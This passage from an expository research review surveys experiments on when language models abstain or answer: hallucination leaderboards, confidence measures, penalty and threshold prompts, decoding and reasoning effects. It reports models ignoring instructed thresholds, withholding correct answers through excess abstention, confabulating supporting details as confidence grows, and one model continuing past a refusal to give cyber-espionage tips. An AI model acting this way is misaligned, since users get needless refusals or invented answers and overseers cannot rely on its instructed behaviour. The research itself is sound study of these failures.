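Here too, larger models did little better than smaller ones, as one would expect on questions where a better memory is no help.

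Kirichenko and colleagues found that training reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Abstention got worse even in maths and science, the subjects on which developers train these models most directly. This is surprising because working step by step might be expected to help a model notice that a maths problem lacks a necessary number. Rewarding models only for correct answers is a possible cause.

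A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), indicates that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, training them to detect unsolvable problems better would not be enough, because they also fail to use that information when they reply.

Results from 2026 show that reasoning models can abstain often, at least when they lack knowledge. Argon had its 4% hallucination rate at its highest reasoning setting. A few months earlier, another reasoning model, Grok 4.20, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 17%. These results are compatible with AbstentionBench because the models are newer, the questions are of a different kind, and Artificial Analysis explicitly tells models to admit when they don't know. A model that has learned to decline obscure factual questions could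 still accept a false premise.

### Why the differences have no single cause

Any two released models differ in several ways at once, and each difference can change how often they abstain. The most basic difference is how much they know. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, so each model's rate comes from a different set of questions, about 32% of the test for Fable 5.1 and about 41% for Carbon. A more knowledgeable model may be left with questions on which it has a plausible but mistaken idea, and those could be harder to decline than questions on which it has no idea.

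Models also differ in their training, and developers disclose little about it. A new model may have been trained on more text, with more examples of "I don't know" and different rewards. Even a comparison between successive models from one company, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, can't separate the effects of these changes.

Users can change a model's reasoning effort without retraining it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the index at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort, so the additional reasoning brought no gain, though a one-point drop is too small to show that it did harm. A listed score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. Artificial Analysis also normally samples replies from reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness, and from other models at a temperature of 0.

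Instructions can have a much larger effect. Kalai and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA by telling it to guess. Artificial Analysis advises every model not to guess, which makes the comparison fair but probably lowers the rates it reports. Ordinary users seldom give such advice, and a chatbot's developer may have added hidden instructions.

Some replies do not come from the model named on the leaderboard. The entries for Fable 5.1 are labeled "default fallback", which means another model may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this worked for Fable 5, an earlier version. Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the Intelligence Index tasks in its place, mostly science questions, and Artificial Analysis included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with the substitute's answers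 and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Safety refusals can also directly lower the hallucination rate, because Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions use "not attempted" both when a model refuses and when it says it does not know.

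## Behavioural experiments that measure the threshold

To estimate a model's threshold, researchers need to measure its confidence on each question, preferably before it has the option to abstain. They can then see how confident it has to be before it answers. Leaderboards aren't enough for this because they show how often a model abstains but not how confident it was when it did. Kumaran and colleagues used this method with GPT-4o and three other models, and found all four abstained more when their confidence was low. Other researchers announced penalties for wrong answers and found that models hardly abstained.

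### Reading confidence from outside

The most direct measure is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. Kumaran and colleagues first recalibrated this probability by temperature scaling, which, as described earlier, divides the logits by a constant. They chose the constant on a separate set of questions. If the logit of a model's preferred option is 8.2 higher than that of each of the three other options, the softmax function gives the preferred option a probability of 99.9%. Dividing the logits by 4.1, the constant for GPT-4o, reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to about 71%. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model was so overconfident that it needed a constant of 29.3.

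Researchers can also ask a model to rate its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and had it choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works with any chatbot because it needs no access to probabilities. Its weakness is that many models rate almost everything as nearly certain, as Moon found with small open models.

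Terven and colleagues' method, described earlier, gives a third measure, often written P(True). Moon asks the model in a fresh chat whether its answer is correct, once with each order of the two reply options, and averages the results. He also uses P(IK), for "I know", which he gets by asking the model, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. He recalibrates both numbers on questions with known answers before treating them as probabilities of being right.

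To measure agreement across samples, a researcher asks a model the same question several times and checks how often the answers mean the same thing. This is useful when the model writes its own answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, which splits its probability among the wordings. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard was a minimal version that abstained when two answers disagreed. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

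### GPT-4o with and without an option to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. A language model wrote the three wrong options: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. Some wrong options were easy to rule out, such as the unrelated option "Golden Gate" for a question about who received an engineering award in 2010.

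In the first round, the models had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded their confidence. In the second round, the models saw the same questions with a fifth choice, to abstain. Besides offering this choice, the new instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. They also told the model to abstain if it saw no clearly correct option, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry."

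| Model | Correct, first round | Correct, second round | Wrong, second round | Abstained | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |

GPT-4o was not good at choosing which questions to abstain on. Its right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong ones from 363 to 134, so it lost about three right answers for every two errors it avoided. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Under the scoring rule derived earlier, abstaining like this improves the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 points.

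### Where the threshold lies

To estimate the threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the second-round decisions:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × C + β_D × D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's first-round confidence. D is a difficulty score, the share of 20 runs with reshuffled options in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher D means an easier question. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, which happens at a confidence of

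C* = −(β₀ + β_D × D)/β_C.

This indifference point is the fitted threshold in the table, about 77% for GPT-4o. In the fullest fit, the coefficient on confidence is −5.26 and everything else adds up to about 4.03 on an average question, which gives 4.03/5.26 ≈ 0.77. But the estimate is sensitive to the choice of fit. For a fit with confidence alone, Kumaran and colleagues list coefficients of 2.75 and −4.87, which would put the threshold at 56%.

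GPT-4o shifts gradually from abstaining to answering around this point. The same coefficients put its abstention rate at about 74% when its confidence is 57%, 37% when it is 87%, and about 26% when it is 97%. Its decisions may be erratic, or the threshold may be sharper than it looks, because errors in measuring confidence would flatten the fitted curve.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether three factors other than confidence could explain the abstentions: the difficulty score, a measure of how closely Wikipedia passages matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's topic and wording. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. Once they controlled for confidence, difficulty added almost nothing. GPT-4o's abstentions therefore depended more on its confidence on that presentation of the question than on how hard it generally found the question.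 Gemma, however, abstained more on harder questions even at the same confidence.

Confidence was the best predictor of abstention, but it left much unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than always predicting the average rate, confidence alone reached 0.106 for GPT-4o, and all the predictors together reached 0.139. Because a correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma's activations, an experiment covered later with other interventions.

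### Telling the model which threshold to use

In another round, Kumaran and colleagues told each model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, and to give the answer only if that probability was above a stated threshold. Otherwise, the model was to output "5", the option to consult an all-knowing model. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

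All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but most did not follow it exactly. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time was

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would go on answering until the threshold reached 80%. With a stated threshold of 60%, GPT-4o should answer at this confidence, but the fit has it abstaining about 61% of the time.

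The formula also implies that GPT-4o abstains more often than not when its confidence is below about 54%, even if the threshold is zero. This fits a figure Moon takes from the same study, in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%.

| Model | Scale (weight on confidence) | Shift | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
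| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| Exact compliance | 1 | 0 | 80% |

The scale measures how far the instructed threshold must rise to offset a one-point rise in the model's confidence. It is nearly two points for GPT-4o and about two thirds of a point for Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models weigh errors and needless abstentions differently, but they do not establish whether this comes from preference training.

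The T₅₀ figures in this table leave out the effect of question difficulty, which makes DeepSeek look almost perfect. The effect is small for GPT-4o, but for DeepSeek, applying the published coefficient would move T₅₀ from 76% to about 96% on a question of average difficulty. DeepSeek would then often answer when the instruction called for abstaining.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction acts mainly on the decision rule and leaves confidence largely unchanged, because first-round confidence still predicts abstention at every threshold. But the models reported that confidence before they saw any threshold, so the instruction couldn't have altered it. The instruction may also have changed how confident the models were when they made the decision. The probabilities they gave to the four options in this later round already reflected the decision. These probabilities predicted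 abstention almost completely (a correlation of −0.91), and the stated threshold added little to the prediction. Confidence therefore needs to be measured before a model has the option to abstain.

### Why stated confidence adds information

A model's stated confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right than its answer probability. On a common measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored between 0.53 and 0.60 across the four models, and answer probability between 0.63 and 0.75. Yet stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in every model, even when the fit already included answer probability. For GPT-4o, it raised the measure of fit from 0.153 to 0.215.

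The answer probability measures how strongly the model favours one option over the other three. A model can strongly favour the best of four options and still have low confidence that it is correct. The stated rating measures the model's judgement of whether an answer it has already given is right, which is closer to the decision to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues propose that each measure captures part of a richer internal state, and their decoding of Gemma's activations, covered later, supports this.

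They add that the results don't prove the model has a separate process for evaluating itself. A general habit of cautious wording could also lower the stated rating and raise abstention. In either case, a signal only slightly better than chance at spotting errors seems to affect whether the model abstains, which may be one reason GPT-4o withheld so many right answers.

### Penalties that models ignored

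In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told models the penalty for a wrong answer instead of giving them a threshold. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model and Kimi K2, on school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompt told the model to maximise its expected reward and to think step by step. A control condition left out the points.

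With a penalty of 100, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 99% sure (100/101). The medical questions listed "I don't know" as a fifth option, but no model chose it in about 70,000 replies across all the penalties. The models' error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25, even a model with a 6% error rate would average 0.94 − 0.06 × 25 = −0.56 points, so it would score higher by never answering. The models abstained almost as rarely on the maths problems.

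On the science questions, however, the models did respond to the penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still far too low for a 99% threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues give two examples of models weighing the penalty in their reasoning, but neither is a clear success or failure. DeepSeek-V3 called a salary problem ambiguous, drafted "I don't know", and then answered 99,076.92, which was marked wrong. If both salaries rose by 40%, as the question seems to intend, that answer is correct: (40,000 + 40,000/1.3) × 1.4. R1 abstained on a problem about kittens that has a straightforward answer (7 + 21 + 12 = 40). At a penalty of 100, a few errors in the answer key can cancel a model's entire score.

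Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same insensitivity in ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for a confidence figure with each answer to check whether the models' decisions matched their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or more, although even a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence to justify answering. Its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence on only about a quarter of the questions. The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so increased confidence does not explain why they kept answering.

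Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide when to answer. This raised every model's score, but at these penalties none scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The threshold was therefore only part of the problem, because the models' stated confidence was also too high. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, with a calibration error of 84 points.

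### Why the experiments disagree

Kumaran et al. and Mohamadi et al. both tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the SimpleQA questions, none of the medical questions and at most 20.8% of the science questions.

An explicit option to abstain doesn't explain this, because the medical questions had one too, but the instructions were very different. Kumaran and colleagues urged caution and suggested that the right answer might be missing. Mohamadi and colleagues gave a points table and left the model to work out that a penalty of 25 calls for 96% confidence. Some models may fail at that step, but this is probably not the whole problem, because Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low, and this made almost no difference.

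The type of question also matters. With the same prompt, GPT-4o abstained only on the science questions, which the models found harder than the medical ones. Difficulty alone doesn't make models abstain, since those in Wang and colleagues' study kept answering on Humanity's Last Exam. Obscure facts may be easier to decline than problems that a model can work through to some answer. Consistent with this, GPT-5-mini hardly abstained in Wang and colleagues' test but declined 63% of SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, even with no penalty mentioned.

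Reasoning could also contribute. Kumaran and colleagues used models without reasoning training and asked for a single number, while Mohamadi and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens of step-by-step work. Models trained to reason were among the least responsive to penalties. But GPT-4o, which has no such training, never abstained on the medical questions either. Nobody has yet varied the instructions, the questions and the reasoning one at a time.

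Kumaran and colleagues also selected for models and prompts that produced abstentions. They tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. The instructed-threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed with Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Selecting this way is reasonable for studying how models abstain, but it gives little evidence of how often models respond to thresholds in general. With Llama included and Gemma on the original prompt, two of the five models would have looked much like those in the penalty tests in at least one round.

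### How much depends on the wording

Moon's experiment separates the effect of offering the option to abstain from the effect of the threshold. He gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, with and without a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Adding that line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point when the line was included, and slightly reduced it when the line was left out.

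Some decisions also contradicted each other. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. A model that followed the rule with a fixed level of confidence could not do this.

Other wordings had large effects at the same 75% threshold. Abstention was 24% when Moon expressed the rule as a points penalty, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of it. A line asking for a brief reply lowered abstention to 9%. Giving permission to abstain without any threshold produced 55% abstention.

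To test whether the models could apply a threshold, Moon told them the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The average rose to 0.182 when he posed the same choice without a question or answer, so seeing an answer seems to make the threshold harder to apply. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on the version with an answer, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own confidence, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by at most 3.4 points.

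A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Using recalibrated P(True), Moon's program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The models therefore had some information about their own accuracy that they weren't using when told to follow a threshold. But the program needs suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, it answered too often at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

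These are small models, and the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to stated thresholds, though too weakly. But newer and larger models are also sensitive to wording. *I-CALM* tested a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, on questions that all had answers. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97% to 29%, and Llama 3 8B's fell to 0.2%.

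*I-CALM* adds an explicit reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. If p is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7. With this reward, a request for stated confidence, and honesty principles, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It kept 81% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 47% under the plain instruction, but it also gave more wrong answers. Of the three components, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect.

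### When the user presses for an answer

*I-CALM* requires a model that abstains to then give its best guess. The published rates imply that when GPT-5 mini abstained under the plain "I don't know" instruction, about 36% of its guesses were right. A user who pressed it for an answer would therefore get a false one nearly twice as often as a correct one. Because the experiment required a guess every time, it does not show how often a model would answer when pressed by an ordinary user.

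A user's insistence on a claim can make a model more likely to abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a claim along with retrieved evidence and varied how the claim appeared in the conversation. When a user insisted on the claim and the evidence was neutral, abstention rose by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5, compared with no claim, but hardly changed in Gemma. A confident statement of the claim in an earlier assistant turn lowered abstention by 32 points in Gemma and 7 in gpt-oss.

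The insisting user had asked the model to confirm the claim, so replying "I can't confirm that" counted as an abstention. The increase in abstentions may therefore come from the request for confirmation as much as from the pressure. Pressing a model to give its own answer could easily reduce abstentions instead.

The wording of the pressure also matters. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often small models gave way under pressure on questions they had initially handled correctly. Across 12 alternative wordings, the average rate was 13 to 29 percentage points lower than with the standard script, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the rates for individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard script's rate to 8 points above it.

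## Decoding experiments: first token, answer format, sampling and reasoning

Whether a model answers or abstains depends partly on how software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, since each token affects the ones after it. Developers control this selection, the form the reply must take, and how much the model writes before answering. Some of these choices change which questions the model abstains on, while others mostly make its replies vary from run to run.

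### Temperature

The software can either pick the most probable token every time (*greedy decoding*) or draw one at random (*sampling*). The *temperature* T controls how random the draw is, because the software divides every logit by T before the softmax. Researchers do the same division when they recalibrate confidence.

Suppose the first token opens an answer with probability 0.55 and an abstention with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding answers every time. Sampling at temperature 1 abstains 45% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the logits double, which squares the probabilities before the softmax rescales them to add up to 1:

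P(abstain) = 0.45² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.2025 / 0.505 ≈ 0.40.

Temperature 2 takes the square roots of the probabilities instead, which gives about 47%. With two possible openings, higher temperatures bring the less likely one's rate closer to 50%, but no temperature can bring it above 50%.

Temperature can still change how often a model abstains overall. If a model abstains with probability 10% on 90 questions and 90% on ten others, greedy decoding abstains on 10 of the 100, and sampling at temperature 1 abstains on about 18 (9 + 9). The rate nearly doubles only because the model is likely to answer most of the questions, so sampling changes about nine answers to abstentions and about one abstention to an answer.

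Greedy decoding can also favour answering when an abstention can begin with several different tokens. If one answer token has probability 0.4 and three different abstention tokens have 0.2 each, greedy decoding answers, although sampling would abstain 60% of the time.

Temperature has a small measured effect on abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models true/false questions with "Unknown" as a third option. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 percentage points. When they re-ran the questions on which a model had wrongly chosen "Unknown", the model repeated that answer all three times for 66.1% of them. The figure would have been 8.2% if each run had been an independent draw at the model's average rate. Most of these abstentions therefore depend on the question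 rather than chance.

One likely reason is that later training makes the first token very predictable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B puts nearly all its probability on a single first token when it solves school maths problems, while the pretrained version spreads it more widely. If one first token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, even a temperature of 2 raises the second only to about 9%.

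### Whether a model changes course

A model computes each token from the question and everything it has written so far, so its earlier words affect which words are likely to come next (*path dependence*). After "The film came out in", a year is by far the most likely continuation, even if the model was almost as likely to abstain as to answer at the start.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, showed how much the opening of an answer can matter in early models that read images. When a separate classifier labeled a question unanswerable, their program replaced the model's first token with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and let the model continue. One model, LLaVA, had invented an answer about where a piece of mail came from. With the new opening, it wrote that the image alone didn't show the sender's location.

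A model can depart from the opening it is given. InstructBLIP, given an opening that declined a harmful request, went on to offer tips for cyber espionage. This is a single example, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the preference they measured before the first token matched the full reply 97.6% of the time on average. Reversals therefore seem rare, at least with greedy decoding and replies of up to 256 tokens.

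The first token matters less in a worked solution, which can begin in many ways and still reach the same result, than in a one-word reply, which leaves no room for correction. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forcing the instruction-tuned Gemma to start with any of its 20 most likely tokens barely changed its accuracy on maths problems. The pretrained version's accuracy fell from 70% with its most likely token to 55% with its twentieth.

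### What the first token predicts

Zhao, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities at the first token could be used to detect an unanswerable question, even when the model goes on to answer it. They used VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, each paired with a question about the image. They recorded the logits of every possible first token (32,000 in LLaVA) for each question, then trained a simple classifier on these logits.

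The classifier distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 83% accuracy, while calling every question answerable would have been right about 68% of the time. Classifiers trained on the second and third tokens did worse. Zhao, Xu and colleagues suggest that the model loses information about answerability as it conditions on its own answer.

A control experiment in the same paper weakens the claim that this signal is hidden knowledge about the question. A classifier trained on the output of CLIP, the image-and-text model that supplies LLaVA's vision component, reached 80.5%, and one given only the image reached 76%. Much of the signal may therefore come from general features of the photographs, such as poor quality, rather than from whether the image answers the particular question.

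Nguyen and colleagues later found a similar signal in text models without training a classifier. They used their commit-abstain margin to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The margin scored between 0.640 and 0.913 across ten models and three benchmarks. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some measures of output probability work less well. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) found that Pythia's output probabilities overlapped heavily for answerable and unanswerable questions. Pythia is an older family of pretrained models with no later training in declining questions, so its probabilities may be weak evidence about abstention.

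The first token can also mislead researchers who treat it as the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens. A model may begin with "I believe the answer is A", so its first token isn't an option, or it may begin with the ordinary word "A", which looks like a choice of option A.

### Asking for a bare answer, or offering "Unknown"

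Models respond differently to a prompt that ends with "Answer:". In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Llama model followed this cue with a name in 52–59% of cases and otherwise began with a sentence such as "There is no information". Qwen3.5-35B-A3B began with a name for 674 of 675 question pairs. The experiment had no version without the cue, so it can't show how much the cue contributed.

Ling and colleagues isolated the effect of adding an option. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose premises determined whether a conclusion was true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The order of the options made little difference.

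The choice of word for abstaining had little effect. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. In one reply, a model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

They argue that the models can solve these problems but abstain because they are given the option. The evidence supports only part of this. With the option removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, it would get k + (1 − k)/2 right, which makes k about 32%. On this estimate, the models could only guess at roughly two thirds of the problems they had abstained on.

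Removing the "Unknown" option also makes the task easier. With only "True" and "False" available, a model that can't prove a conclusion may choose "False" by elimination. With "Unknown" available, it must distinguish conclusions that the statements contradict from those they neither prove nor contradict. The models chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so they weren't choosing it regardless of the problem.

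Adding an "Unknown" option to four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects produced abstention rates of only 0.2% to 7.4%. Similarly, no model chose "I don't know" on Mohamadi and colleagues' medical questions. An extra option can therefore greatly change how often models abstain, but only on some kinds of question.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Many recent models can reply with or without first writing out their reasoning, using the same weights. Comparing these two modes isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because those models also differ in their training.

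In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) switched reasoning on and off in 13 models. They asked 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that appeared in its online wiki only after March 2025, and 700 that the older wiki pages could answer. The models worked either from memory or with five passages from the older pages. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each of four models said it lacked the information.

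| Model | From memory, reasoning off | From memory, reasoning on | With passages, reasoning off | With passages, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 6.7% | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0% | 11.4% | 44.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |

When the 13 models worked from memory, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight and significantly increased it in none. Across all 13, correct abstention fell by an average of 14 points.

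Gemini 2.5 Flash is one example of such a fall. When it answered from memory, reasoning raised the share of answerable questions it attempted from 69.9% to 95.9%, and its accuracy on them from 23.8% to 38.5%. But it also stopped abstaining on most of the unanswerable ones. By the formulas given earlier, its sensitivity was low both without reasoning (0.40) and with it (0.24), while its criterion fell from −0.32 to −1.62. The main change was a stronger tendency to answer everything, which could come from a lower threshold or from higher confidence on all questions.

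The result also depends on what counts as an abstention. Many of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Qwen3 32B with reasoning replied that the game had no such item, so it would provide 0 points. The item exists and provides 4. Thakur and colleagues count such replies as failures to abstain, since the model had no basis for claiming that the item didn't exist. Their finding about reasoning changed when they counted denials as abstentions instead.

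When the models had passages to read, reasoning made Qwen3 8B better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions and Gemma 4 31B worse. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B abstained correctly far more often and still attempted 98% of the answerable questions.

Two other experiments found that reasoning had small or mixed effects on abstention. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen models with reasoning switched on were slightly less likely to choose an abstention option on medical questions. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested prompts that asked models to reason explicitly about questions on a robot's surroundings. Abstention improved slightly in the smallest models and got worse in those with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

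### More reasoning, more answers

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how much each of 14 models reasoned. They adjusted an effort setting for some models and a token budget for others. For the rest, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. The models had no search tools, and the researchers instructed most of them to answer only if sure.

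More reasoning did little to improve accuracy in most models, but it often changed how many questions they got wrong. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered incorrectly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

Most of these changes came from the models' willingness to answer, which extra reasoning raised in gpt-oss-20b and lowered in Grok-3 mini. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Of the errors Grok-3 mini avoided at higher effort, 93.1% became abstentions, not right answers.

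Zhao, Hooi and Ng give a theoretical reason why accuracy hardly improved. A fixed model without outside sources has only the information about a fact that its weights retained from training, and further computation can't add to it. Computation can help the model use that information better, but it can't recover a person's birthday that the model never learned. The theory doesn't predict whether the model will answer more often, so only experiments can show that.

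In one test, more reasoning helped GPT-5-mini only when it could search for evidence. With search, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

The written reasoning suggests that confidence can grow without new evidence. In one example, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to being "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong, and invented supporting details along the way. This looks more like rising confidence than a falling threshold for answering, although the wording of the reasoning may not reliably reflect the confidence behind the final reply.

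Zhao, Hooi and Ng also report that the wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long on average, so 17% of one is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a low-effort trace. The lower percentage therefore doesn't mean the model settles on the wrong answer sooner.

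### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Although the final reply depends on the trace, a model often gives an answer even after writing in the trace that information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues found confident final answers after traces that expressed uncertainty.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that models needed at most about the first quarter of a reasoning trace to identify the missing information. They kept reasoning anyway, even though the prompt told them to abstain and stop as soon as possible. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more. In a comparison study, 83 people spent about the same time on each kind.

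A model can also reach an answer in its reasoning trace but leave it out of the final reply. When Ling and colleagues' models chose "Unknown" on solvable problems, a separate language model judged that 40.6% of the traces supported the correct answer. That judge made many errors, so the figure is approximate.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, used a model's written expressions of doubt to decide when to stop its reasoning. They compared reasoning traces on solvable maths problems with traces on versions that lacked necessary information, and extracted 102 phrases typical of the second set, such as "impossible to determine". A program then searched for these phrases as a model reasoned, checking every 250 tokens whether there were too many.

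Their first rule compares the number of phrases with the number expected on solvable problems. If the average gap between phrases is μ tokens, with standard deviation σ, and N phrases have appeared after t tokens, the rule computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 100. The expected count after 1,000 tokens is then 10 phrases, so a count of 20 gives Z = (20 − 10)/√10 ≈ 3.2. With 20 planned checks and a 5% allowed chance of wrongly stopping on a solvable problem, the cut-off is about 2.8, so the program stops the model.

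The second rule uses phrase density, the number of phrases divided by the number of tokens written so far. The program takes a set of traces on solvable problems, finds the highest density in each, and sets the cut-off so that only about 5% of these peaks exceed it. This guarantees a false-stop rate of at most 5% if new solvable problems resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

Xie and colleagues set the cut-offs on one collection of school maths problems and tested 12 reasoning models on four others. These are the average results for the second rule:

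| Test | Unsolvable: model abstained without the rule | Unsolvable: rule stopped the model | Solvable: rule stopped the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 70.9% | 5.4% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 48.7% | 5.5% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 73.4% | 3.2% |
| MMLU (maths) | 0.5% | 75.3% | 2.6% |

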